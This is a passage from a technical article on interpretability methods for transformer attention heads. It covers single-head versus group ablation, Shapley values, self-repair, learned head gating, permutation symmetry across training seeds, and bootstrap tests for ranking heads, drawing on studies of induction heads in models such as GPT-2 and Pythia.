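Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied another model with two attention-only layers of eight heads. Each input showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again, whose label the model had to give. The labels changed at random from input to input, so the model had to look them up in the context rather than memorise them. It reached 99.99% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels in the context.

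Singh and colleagues scored each second-layer head by its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight heads showed some induction behaviour by this measure, and L1H3 had the highest score. (This head is unrelated to the L1H3 in the invented examples.) They then zero-ablated the second-layer heads in two ways.

1. They removed one head and kept the other seven. Removing L1H3 cost only one or two percentage points of accuracy, and removing any other head cost almost nothing.
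2. They kept one head and removed the other seven. L1H3 alone got 98% of the inputs right. L1H2 alone got 75%, although removing it from the intact model had made almost no difference.

The single-head ablations correctly identify L1H3 as the strongest head, but they make it look only slightly useful and the other heads useless. The other seven heads together did about as well as L1H3 alone. Singh and colleagues therefore warn against relying only on ablations that remove parts from an otherwise intact model.

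They describe the heads as additive. When they switched the heads on one by one, from the highest attention score to the lowest, the loss fell at every step, even when they left L1H3 off throughout. Each extra head therefore helped, but this doesn't show that the heads' separate contributions add up exactly. The attention scores agreed well with how each head performed alone, so in this model attention was a better guide to what a head could do than the effect of ablating only that head.

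The first layer also had redundant previous-token heads. L0H1, L0H2 and L0H5 all showed the previous-token attention pattern. Only L0H2 had a strong effect when removed alone, but each of the three was enough on its own to bring at least one of the leading induction heads above chance. With only L0H2 and L1H3 active and the second layer's value vectors kept as they were in the intact model, accuracy was 90%.

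Singh and colleagues tested how the first-layer heads helped by removing groups of them while freezing part of the second layer's computation. In pattern-preserving ablation, they froze the second layer's attention patterns, so removing first-layer heads could change only what the second-layer heads copied. In the other version, they froze the value vectors, so the removal could change only where the second-layer heads attended.

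| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with later attention frozen | Accuracy with later values frozen |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The three previous-token heads contributed almost entirely by directing the induction heads' attention, as the two-step account predicts. The other five contributed by changing what the induction heads copied, which the account leaves out. An attention map would have identified the previous-token heads but not the contribution of the other five. Singh and colleagues also used the weights alone to compute a standard measure of how strongly two heads are connected. It picked out the main connections but was much noisier than ablation.

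Five models with different initial weights gave similar results, and the heads with the highest attention scores could mostly solve the task alone. Changing the seed that set the order of the data made little or no difference. However, the analysis pooled the forty second-layer heads from the five models and did not report which head was strongest in each. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the role recurs across seeds, but does not show whether the head that fills it is in the same position each time.

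Another of their experiments suggests that the role isn't tied to one particular head. They trained the model eight more times from the same initial weights, each time with only one of the eight second-layer heads active. Every head learned the task, though later than the full model. L1H3 learned it fastest, which may be why it became the strongest head when all eight trained together. Across the five initial seeds, heads that learned faster alone tended to be stronger in the full model, but this link was weaker than the one between attention scores and accuracy.

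However, first-layer heads from one run did not transfer easily to another. Singh and colleagues froze the first layer of a trained model and trained a new second layer on top. The new layer learned much faster when it was initialized from the same seed as the first layer than when it was initialized from a different one. They attribute this to each model using its own directions in the residual stream to pass information between layers.

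### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as the difference in loss between two positions in a text. Many other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model completes a new example of a task after seeing several in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt tested both in their twelve language models, which had 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that different heads mattered most for each measure.

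The study compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the demonstrated task. It identified induction heads by measuring attention on repeated random tokens, and function-vector heads by patching. The patching experiment took prompts whose examples had wrong answers, replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

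Yin and Steinhardt then mean-ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads did. The second result at first seemed to support the view that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning.

However, induction heads and function-vector heads were not independent. Few heads were in the top 2% for both scores, but in most models the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing many induction heads could therefore also remove function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations but spared the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as much as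 removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it sharply. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects.

The result was different for the difference in token loss, the measure Olsson and colleagues used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this measure more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as the models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, neither group had a significantly larger effect than random heads. Depending on the measure, a researcher could therefore ablate the same two groups in the same model and reach opposite conclusions about which matters more for "in-context learning".

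The result for the small models seems to conflict with the large effects that Olsson and colleagues found, and differences between the studies make it hard to say why. Yin and Steinhardt's models had MLP layers, and the two teams selected heads differently and replaced the ablated heads' outputs with different values. The smallest of Yin and Steinhardt's twelve models also has only 48 heads, so the top 2% is a single head.

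The few-shot comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their causal effect on few-shot prompts but selected induction heads by attention alone. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, which reduced this problem, but the heads that most improve the answers on one set of few-shot tasks are likely to matter on others. A fairer test of single heads would be to ablate every head under both measures and compare the two rankings.

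Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads through training in seven of the models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. This evidence comes from the two scores, not from ablating the heads at each stage, and some heads may have been performing both functions at once. But if a head's role can change during a single run, comparisons between seeds should use the same stage of training as well as the same measure.

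## Why can removing heads one at a time miss the heads that matter?

Ablating a head can barely reduce the model's performance if another head can do the same work, so ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone may put a minor head first.

In an invented model with three heads, heads A and B can each do the main job alone, and head C adds a small improvement. The model scores 1 if at least one of A and B is active, plus 0.1 if C is active.

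| Heads removed | Score | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | |
| A | 1.1 | 0 |
| B | 1.1 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Heads A and B are redundant with each other, so each looks useless when removed alone, and C is the strongest head by the usual definition. Only removing A and B together reveals the redundancy.

### Sharing the credit between heads

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, gives A and B credit for their effect on the score. To compute it, we start with every head switched off, switch the heads on one at a time in some order, and record how much each one raises the score. A head's Shapley value is the average increase it produces over all possible orders.

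Three heads can be added in six orders. In the three where A comes before B, A adds 1 to the score. In the other three, B has already added that 1, so A adds 0. A's average contribution is therefore 0.5, and B's is the same by symmetry. C adds 0.1 in every order. The three values sum to 1.1, the intact model's score.

Single-head ablation measures only one term in this average, a head's contribution when it is added after all the others. A contributes nothing in that case, which has a weight of one third. The Shapley value also counts what A adds when no other head is active (weight one third), when only B is active (one sixth) and when only C is active (one sixth).

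A Shapley value doesn't show how heads depend on one another, though. In the minimal "fern" mechanism, a previous-token head and an induction head work in series, and removing either one breaks the task. If the score is 1 with both heads and 0 otherwise, each head again has a Shapley value of 0.5. Two heads that each add 0.5 independently would have the same values.

| How the two heads combine | Remove one | Remove both | Restore one when both are off | Shapley values |
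|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Their contributions add | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

We can distinguish the three cases by comparing the effect of removing heads together with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The joint effect is larger than the sum when the heads are redundant, smaller when they are in series, and equal when their contributions add.

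Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these relations OR, AND and ADDER gates. They show that removing parts from a working model can recover complete AND and ADDER gates, but not complete OR gates. Restoring parts to a corrupted run can recover complete OR and ADDER gates, but not complete AND gates.

A common search method tests components in turn and discards any whose removal barely affects performance. If it tested A first in the invented model, it would discard A, because removing A alone has no effect. Removing B would then worsen performance by 1, so the search would keep B. If it started with B, it would discard B and keep A. The same trained model can therefore yield two different circuits, and a researcher who ran the search once on each of two training seeds might mistake an effect of testing order for a difference between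 the models.

Chen and colleagues propose running both a removal search and a restoration search, then comparing the results. Connections that only restoration finds belong to OR gates, those that only removal finds belong to AND gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. If one search is stricter than the other, some ADDER connections will appear in only one result and be mislabeled. Real heads fit these categories only roughly. For example, the induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied each lowered the loss further, yet the strongest could nearly solve the task alone.

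### Self-repair

In the invented model, removing A or B doesn't change the other's output. In a real model, ablating a head changes the residual stream that every later component reads, so those components may write something different. Self-repair happens when those changes partly make up for the missing head. Two heads in the same layer can be redundant, but neither can repair the other this way because neither receives the other's output.

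Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this using a head's direct effect, the part of the correct token's logit that comes straight from the head's own output without passing through later components. With no compensation or other later reaction, ablation would change the logit by exactly the change in the direct effect. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

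If ablating a head removes its entire direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

One study resample-ablated individual heads in seven models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, on ordinary training text. For each head, it focused on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, meaning that components after the ablated head compensated for its loss. In early layers, ablation tended to make later components work worse instead.

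The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a repaired head still lowered the correct token's logit somewhat on average. The amount of repair also varied too much for a single percentage to describe. For the same head, the model could repair almost nothing on one token and overcompensate on another, raising the correct token's logit. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that showed no clear relation to how the logit changed after ablation, which suggests that the model may almost fully repair the loss of some heads.

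Part of the effect comes from the rescaling before the final output, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller factor S′, which magnifies the evidence from all the other components. For a head whose output reaches only this last step, Rushing and Nanda derive

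change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose, with invented figures, that the original logit is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The new logit is (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of only 0.31. The 2% change in scale has made up the other 0.19, even though no component has taken over the head's job.

In their measurements, this rescaling made up about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They limited the share on each token to between 0 and 100%, and treat the figure as a rough indication. The result also depended on what replaced the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the factor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

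A second mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1, but removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons often produced much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the single most important neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens.

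Backup heads are the best-known example of self-repair. On the indirect object task, GPT-2 small has name-mover heads that copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablate them, other heads, called backup name movers, contribute more to the answer. Rushing and Nanda note that later work explained part of this behaviour by anti-erasure. Certain heads normally suppress a name that earlier heads have already copied, and they suppress it less when those earlier heads are missing. A head can therefore act as a backup without having learned to replace missing heads.

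They also offer a more speculative explanation. Each layer may correct errors that remain in a provisional answer held in the residual stream. If an early head normally corrects an error, nothing is left for a later head with the same ability to correct. When the early head is removed, the error remains and the later head corrects it.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and will still stand out after partial repair. Self-repair can more easily obscure which head is strongest in a small model, because two heads may have similar effects, and a modest difference in how well the model compensates for losing each one can reverse their order. Their measurements also cover only direct effects, so they provide little evidence about a previous-token head, which helps mainly by directing another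 head's attention.

### Removing pairs and larger groups

The simplest remedy is to remove heads together. The sixteen-head example has 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs, and testing them all would expose A and B. If three heads can each do the same job, testing pairs isn't enough, because removing any two leaves a third that still does it. Only one of the 560 possible triples reveals the redundancy. Another useful test, which Singh and colleagues ran, is to keep one head in a layer and remove the others, which adds only one run per head.

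Sixteen heads have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 subsets. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing them all takes less than two hours and gives every joint effect and the exact Shapley values. This soon becomes impossible as models grow. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, but about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. A researcher can still estimate Shapley values for a model of that size by removing heads in randomly sampled orders.

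An exhaustive search still has the problems of ablation. Many of the 65,536 tests leave only a few heads running, and the model's behavior in that state may have little to do with how the intact model works. Shapley values include all of these tests, so they depend on what replaces the removed heads' outputs at least as much as single-head effects do.

### Learning which heads to keep

For larger models, *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient descent instead of searching over subsets of heads. It freezes the model's weights, multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and adjusts all the gates together to lower the loss on the task. Setting a gate to 0 is equivalent to zero-ablating that head.

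Low loss alone doesn't settle the value of every gate. A gate may end near 1 because the model needs the head, or because nothing pushed it away from 1. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, adding a small pressure to open them in one fit and to close them in the other. They then sort the heads by the results:

- A facilitating head keeps its gate open under both pressures.
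- An interfering head ends with its gate closed under both, because the model does better without it.
- An irrelevant head follows whichever pressure is applied.

*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same two fits and the same three labels to look for heads behind overconfident errors.

Redundancy also causes trouble here. In the three-head model, the pressure to close gates should shut off either A or B, making the other head essential. One fit might therefore label A facilitating and B irrelevant, while another might reverse the labels.

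Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds on four models from the Llama 3 family. The figures for the smallest, which has one billion parameters, show how much the labels moved:

| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2% of heads | 72.1% |
| Common sense | 3.9% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 38.3% | 81.1% |

The researchers conclude that these models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation may instead come from the fitting procedure stopping at different points. The labels were most consistent for mathematics, perhaps because it needs more of the heads at once.

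The ten fits in this experiment used different seeds but the same trained weights, so the labels changed while the model stayed the same. Anyone using gates to compare training runs would need several fits per model, or they could mistake ordinary variation between fits for a difference between training seeds. When Nam and colleagues compared their results with patching experiments, they used each head's highest facilitation score across the fits, which indicates whether the head belongs to any sufficient set. In the three-head model, that score would identify both A and B.

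### What to compare a group ablation with

Removing any five heads usually does more damage than removing one, so *Spectral Probe-Circuits* compares the damage from ablating a chosen group with two other measurements. The matched-random control ablates the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers. If this does as much damage as ablating the chosen group, the result shows only that those layers are sensitive. The upper bound ablates every head in those layers. If ablating a small group does nearly as much damage, that group accounts for most of what the heads in those layers contribute to the task.

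Removing heads one at a time can miss their combined effect. In one paper's key-retrieval model, removing four heads together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In the same paper's GPT-2-style model, which has 124 million parameters, removing six selected heads cut accuracy on an induction test from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing matched random heads cut it to 10.6%, and removing all the heads in the selected heads' layers cut it to 0%.

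The random heads removed as a control can also be useful. In OLMoE, a model with seven billion parameters, removing four induction heads reduced accuracy from 4.8% to zero, but removing four random heads from the same layers reduced it to 1.3%. The paper attributes this to other heads in those layers doing related work. A large drop in accuracy from removing random heads can therefore mean that several heads do similar work, or that the chosen heads matter no more than others.

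The control result also depends on which random heads are drawn. For Pythia 1B, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* first reported a single control draw for a larger group, made up of all the heads above a low threshold for induction attention. Removing the randomly drawn heads raised accuracy on the induction examples from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further draws gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.30%, with a mean of 8.02% and a standard deviation of 8.20 percentage points. Further tests on the heads in the first draw found no consistent reason for the improvement.

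A researcher who drew the 0.65% control would have concluded that random heads in these layers matter almost as much as induction heads. The first draw suggested that removing random heads makes the model much better. In OLMo 1B, by contrast, the eight new draws gave 0.75% to 1.95%, close to the intact model's 1.00%.

The paper recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect and accepts a single draw otherwise. But other draws could have such an effect even if the first does not, and extra draws take almost no compute in a small model. Five draws are also few for a statistical claim. If the chosen group were no different from a random one, it would still have the largest effect of the six groups one time in six. Reducing that to one in twenty takes nineteen draws.

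The sixteen-head model is small enough that random draws are sometimes unnecessary. If the chosen group is two heads in the second layer, the other six heads in that layer form only fifteen pairs, and the researcher can test them all. If the group contains five of the layer's eight heads, the remaining three are too few to form a non-overlapping control group of the same size in that layer.

If a researcher picks the pair of heads with the largest effect out of 120 pairs, that pair is guaranteed to have a larger effect than random pairs on the same inputs. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the pair on one set of inputs and testing it on another, or by choosing heads by their attention instead of by ablation.

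### The clearest induction heads in six models

*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, from August 2026, tested how much of a model's ability to copy a repeated sequence depends on its most obvious induction heads. It gave six models repeated blocks of 128 random tokens and defined the gain from repetition as the loss on the first copy of the block minus the loss on the second. It then mean-ablated the five heads with the highest induction attention scores in each model and measured how much of the gain disappeared.

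The study also ablated a larger group containing most or all of these five heads. It found this group from the weights alone, by measuring how strongly the directions each head writes to overlap with those that later heads read from, then clustering heads with unusually strong links. Each figure in the table is the share of the gain that an ablation destroyed. The controls are the same size as the larger group, and their figures are medians of five draws.

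| Model | Five clearest induction heads | Group without those five | Whole group | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
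| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Removing the five clearest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain but never abolished copying. In GPT-2 medium, the loss on the repeated block rose only from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, while in GPT-2 small it rose from 0.21 to 7.65. Part of this range may come from always removing five heads, which is 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but 0.7% of those in GPT-2 large. The number of heads can't fully explain the range, because Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads and still lost 41.3% of the gain.

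Only GPT-2 small has controls matched to the five heads themselves. Removing five random heads from the same layers destroyed a median of 0.5% of its gain and at most 1.4%, so the 60.8% loss is specific to the selected heads. The 63.7% loss for GPT-Neo is much less informative because removing random groups of heads in that model also destroyed most of the gain, and the study treats it as a caveat instead of as evidence. Without GPT-Neo, the range is 3.6% to 60.8%.

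Some of the results for whole groups also need caution. The group in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 heads, more than half of the heads in many layers, so the same-layer controls had to include 222 of the group's own heads. This may explain why removing the controls destroyed 90.5% of the gain, while removing random heads from outside the group destroyed only 2.9%. In GPT-2 large, removing the whole group made the second block harder to predict than the first, so the share of the gain destroyed exceeds 100%. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which suggests that it damaged much more than copying.

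GPT-2 small has a real counterpart to heads A and B. Its group has 30 heads: the five induction heads, the previous-token head L4H11 and 24 others. Removing L4H11 alone destroyed 1.9% of the gain. Removing the 24 others destroyed 13.5%, which was less than the worst of their random controls (36.1%). Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, so removing L4H11 destroys a further 59.4 percentage points of the gain once the 24 others are gone. Testing heads one at a time would have missed L4H11, although by the study's measure of the weights it has the strongest link of any head to the keys of every induction head.

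The same model also shows the pattern expected of heads in series. Removing the five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of the gain, and removing the other 25 destroyed 72.9%. These sum to 133.7%, far more than the 94.7% destroyed by removing both sets together. This is consistent with some of the 25 heads supplying information that the five induction heads use, so that removing either set disrupts much of the same computation.

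These ablations don't show whether the remaining heads were already copying before the five induction heads were removed or began to copy more afterwards. Measuring each remaining head's direct effect before and after the ablation would help distinguish the two, since an increase would point to self-repair and no change would point to existing redundancy.

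## Why would the strongest head have a different number after retraining?

In the invented table of three training seeds, the strongest head was L1H3 in one model, L1H6 in another and L0H2 in the third. This can happen for three reasons. The same function may end up in a different head, because head numbers within a layer are arbitrary. The measurement may rank two nearly equal heads in the wrong order. Or the models may have learned to divide the work among their heads differently, or to do the task in a different way.

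### Swapping two heads

Take a trained model and exchange everything that belongs to L1H3 with everything that belongs to L1H6: the query, key, value and output matrices, and any bias terms. Each head now computes what the other used to compute. But the layer adds up its heads' outputs, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms:

W_O³ · r³ + W_O⁶ · r⁶ = W_O⁶ · r⁶ + W_O³ · r³

The layer therefore adds the same vector to the residual stream as before, and the model gives the same probabilities on every text, apart from rounding. Eight heads have 8! = 40,320 orderings, so for each layer there are 40,320 versions of the model that behave identically and differ only in the order of their heads.

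*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* mentions that the same symmetry in the hidden units of neural networks makes training runs harder to compare. Trott (2025) applies the point to heads in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. A given head number in a standard transformer has no intrinsic reason to do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data.

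The swap shows that other numberings are possible, but not that training reaches them equally often. That takes two more steps.

1. The program draws the initial weights at random, from a distribution that doesn't depend on the head's number. Any set of initial weights θ is therefore exactly as likely as Pθ, the same weights with heads 3 and 6 swapped.
2. Training preserves the swap. On any batch of data, θ and Pθ give the same loss, so the gradient at Pθ is the gradient at θ with the same entries exchanged. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and computes the weight's next step from them. Both averages start at zero, and Adam uses the same formula for every weight. After one step, the two models still differ only by the swap, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

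If training from θ makes L1H3 the strongest head, training from Pθ on the same batches makes L1H6 the strongest. The two starting points are equally likely, so the two outcomes are too. The same is true for any pair of heads in the layer, so each of its H heads has a probability of 1/H of taking a given role. The argument still holds with weight decay and gradient clipping, as long as neither depends on head number.

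A researcher can test this by swapping the strongest head's initial weights with another head's and training again on the same batches. The strongest head should now have the other head's number, unless tiny rounding differences grow during training and make the two runs diverge.

### What chance predicts

Suppose that every training run produces one dominant induction head in a second layer of eight heads. With five independent seeds, the first run can pick any head, and each of the other four matches it with probability 1/8. All five agree with probability

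(1/8)⁴ = 1/4,096

A given head never comes top in five runs with probability (7/8)⁵ ≈ 0.513. The expected number of different heads at the top is therefore

8 × (1 − 0.513) ≈ 3.9

There is a 79% chance that at least two of the five runs have the same top head number, so two matching seeds out of five are no evidence that the role has a preferred position. Five matching seeds would be strong evidence that something had broken the symmetry. One possible cause to check is that the runs started from the same weights by mistake.

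### Where the symmetry stops

Heads cannot be swapped between layers in this way, because each layer depends on the output of earlier layers. If a previous-token head in the first layer is swapped with an induction head in the second, the induction head no longer receives the previous-token information it needs to find a match.

The layer where a role appears also depends on the architecture. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed in or near the last layer of small models, but mostly before the halfway point in models with 24 and 40 layers. A deep model may have several layers that could hold a given role, and *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* found middle-layer heads whose closest match in another run was in a neighbouring layer. The symmetry argument cannot predict how often this happens, and arbitrary numbering cannot explain the move from L1H6 to L0H2 in the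 invented table.

Some architectures also treat the heads within a layer differently from one another. ALiBi, a method of representing word order, lowers each attention score by the distance between the two tokens times a slope that is fixed for each head. With eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 to 1/256. On the repeated blocks of 50 tokens, an induction head has to attend 49 positions back, where the penalty is 24.5 for the steepest slope and 0.19 for the shallowest. Heads with shallow slopes are therefore much better suited to becoming induction heads, while a steep slope suits a previous-token head. Swapping two heads' trained weights without their slopes changes what the model computes, so under ALiBi the same head number could come top in every seed.

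In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. If eight heads form two groups of four, we can reorder the heads within a group or exchange the two groups, but we cannot swap single heads between groups. That leaves 4! × 4! × 2 = 1,152 of the 40,320 orderings. These can still move any head to any position, so each head still has a 1/8 chance of taking a given role. The restriction does affect combinations of roles, because two heads that depend on the same keys have to stay in the same group.

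### Initial weights and data order

When two runs start from independent initial weights, their top heads have the same number only by chance. This is true even if both runs see the same data in the same order, because the swapping argument applies to any fixed sequence of batches.

Runs that share their initial weights may agree more often. Let p_h be the probability that head h comes top when we train from these particular weights with a random data order. Two such runs agree with probability

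Σ_h p_h²

With eight heads, the chance that two runs have the same strongest head is 1/8 if every head is equally likely to be strongest, and higher if the initial weights favour some heads. For example, if one head were strongest in 70% of runs and the other seven split the rest equally, two runs would agree about half the time.

The initial weights seem to favour L1H3 in the model that Singh and colleagues studied, where the head that learned fastest on its own also became the strongest. They suggest that the heads may race to reduce the loss. But how fast each head learned on its own did not predict the order in which the other heads emerged. L1H1 was the third slowest on its own but the second to emerge in the full model, perhaps because L1H3 had already emerged and made L1H1 easier to learn. They also found that the data-order seed made little or no difference, which fits a strong influence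 from the initial weights.

### What the PolyPythias runs can test

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public resource for comparing seeds in small language models. It adds nine training runs at each of five sizes to Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. With the originals, there are ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints saved from before the first training step to the end.

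The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists the number of heads per layer at each size, which is enough to calculate how often head numbers would match by chance. The last column assumes that one head fills the role in every run, always in the same layer.

| Model size (parameters) | Layers | Heads per layer | Expected number of different heads in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 6 | 4 | 3.8 |
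| 31 and 70 million | 6 | 8 | 5.9 |
| 160 million | 12 | 12 | 7.0 |
| 410 million | 24 | 16 | 7.6 |

These runs vary the initial weights and the data together, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. The training program shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences, so each data seed changes the order of the data and also produces sequences that no other seed has.

EleutherAI released six more runs at 160 million parameters to separate the two kinds of seed. Three "data-seed" runs keep the original model's initial weights and change the data seed. Three "weight-seed" runs are supposed to do the reverse. EleutherAI's model list for the *PolyPythias* collection has each of them differing from the original only in the seed for the initial weights.

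Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this description is wrong, because the released weight-seed runs did not use different initialisation seeds. They therefore trained two new models with different initial weights, matching the original setup as closely as they could, and reproduced the original 160-million-parameter model in the same environment for comparison.

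The mistake affects conclusions other researchers have drawn from the released runs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining (2026)* studied which kinds of text contribute most at different stages of training. Its results were highly consistent across runs that supposedly differed only in their initial weights, and it suggested that data order might cause somewhat more variation. If those runs in fact started from the same weights, their consistency can't show how initialisation affects the results.

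A researcher studying attention heads could make the same mistake. If the strongest head kept its number across all the weight-seed runs, the researcher might conclude that the role has a fixed position regardless of the initial weights. Comparing the step 0 checkpoints, which contain the weights before any training, would show whether the runs actually started from different weights.

Training runs differ in what they compute as well as in how their heads are numbered. Two models that differed only in numbering would give the same answer to every question, but Van der Wal and colleagues found that models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately with the original run on individual multiple-choice questions. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. Accuracy was nonetheless similar across seeds at each size, except for two unstable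 runs at 410 million parameters. The study did not analyse individual heads, so we can't tell from this result whether the runs differ in the heads that matter for copying.

The properly separated runs also give some indirect evidence about initial weights. Tang and colleagues trained a teacher model to prefer a particular animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on those numbers. When the student and teacher came from the same base model, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than every control model did. That fell to 47% when their base models shared initial weights but not data order, and to 16% when they shared data order but not initial weights. Shared initial weights therefore seem to make two finished Pythia models more compatible than a shared data order does.

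But the ranking was reversed in another family, OLMo, where the figure was 37% for models that shared initial weights but not training text, and 48% for models that shared training text but not initial weights. The experiment also didn't measure which heads do what. Ablating every head in the data-seed runs and in the retrained weight-seed runs would be more informative. If the top head stays in the same layer, its number should match at the chance rate in the retrained runs and at least that often in the data-seed runs. With only two or three runs of each kind, though, the comparison would reveal only a large difference.

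### Near ties

An ablation effect is an average over a sample of inputs, so another sample would give a slightly different value. If two heads have similar effects, the choice of sample can change which one ranks first.

Suppose a previous-token head has a true effect of 0.30 nats and an induction head has a true effect of 0.28. The researcher ablates each head on the same inputs, subtracts one effect from the other for each input, and averages the differences. If the standard error of this average (its typical sampling error) is 0.015, the true difference of 0.02 is 1.33 standard errors above zero. With normally distributed errors, the induction head would then appear stronger in about 9% of samples.

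Testing both heads on the same inputs makes the comparison much more precise. An input that is unusually sensitive to one ablation is often sensitive to the other, so subtracting one effect from the other cancels much of this shared variation. Suppose each head's effect has a standard error of 0.03 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.875. The standard error of the difference is then 0.015, as above. If the researcher tested the heads on separate samples, it would be 0.042, and the order would be wrong 32% of the time. Tripling the number of shared inputs would reduce the error rate from 9% to about 1%.

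Measurement error can also make the strongest head appear to change layers. If each of the two heads had the same true effect in all five training seeds, and the errors were independent, there would be a 38% chance that the induction head measured as the strongest in at least one seed. The researcher would then report that the strongest head had moved from the first layer to the second, even though the same head was strongest in every model.

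### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a ranking depends on the particular inputs. The researcher stores the effect of every ablation on every input and then does the following:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the stored inputs, with replacement, so that some inputs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average every head's effect over this sample and note which head comes top.
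3. Repeat this several thousand times.

If L1H3 comes top in 99% of the samples, its lead probably doesn't depend on which inputs happened to be tested. If it comes top in 60% and L1H6 in 40%, the researcher should report a near tie instead of a single strongest head. The procedure requires no more runs of the model. It should draw whole sequences, not single tokens, because the 49 predictions in one repeated block are not independent. It should also use the same sample for all the heads, so that the comparison between them stays paired.

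The bootstrap measures only the variation between inputs like those tested, not the variation from using another kind of prompt, ablation method or training run. It is also useless when the inputs are all the same. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, searched Pythia-410M for heads that respond to how often two symbols occur in a prompt. In three of their four conditions, each symbol count had only one possible prompt. The search found the same heads every time, but they point out that this repetition is not evidence about other prompts. In the fourth condition, the order of the symbols was random, and two of the runs had only five heads in common out of the nine selected in either run, even though the trained weights were the same.

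Li and colleagues also prove how large a gap guarantees a correct ranking. They rank heads by each one's direct contribution to the difference between two answers, but the same reasoning applies to any average over independent inputs. With H heads, n inputs and a bound ν on how widely the scores vary between inputs, the top head is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if its lead over the second is greater than

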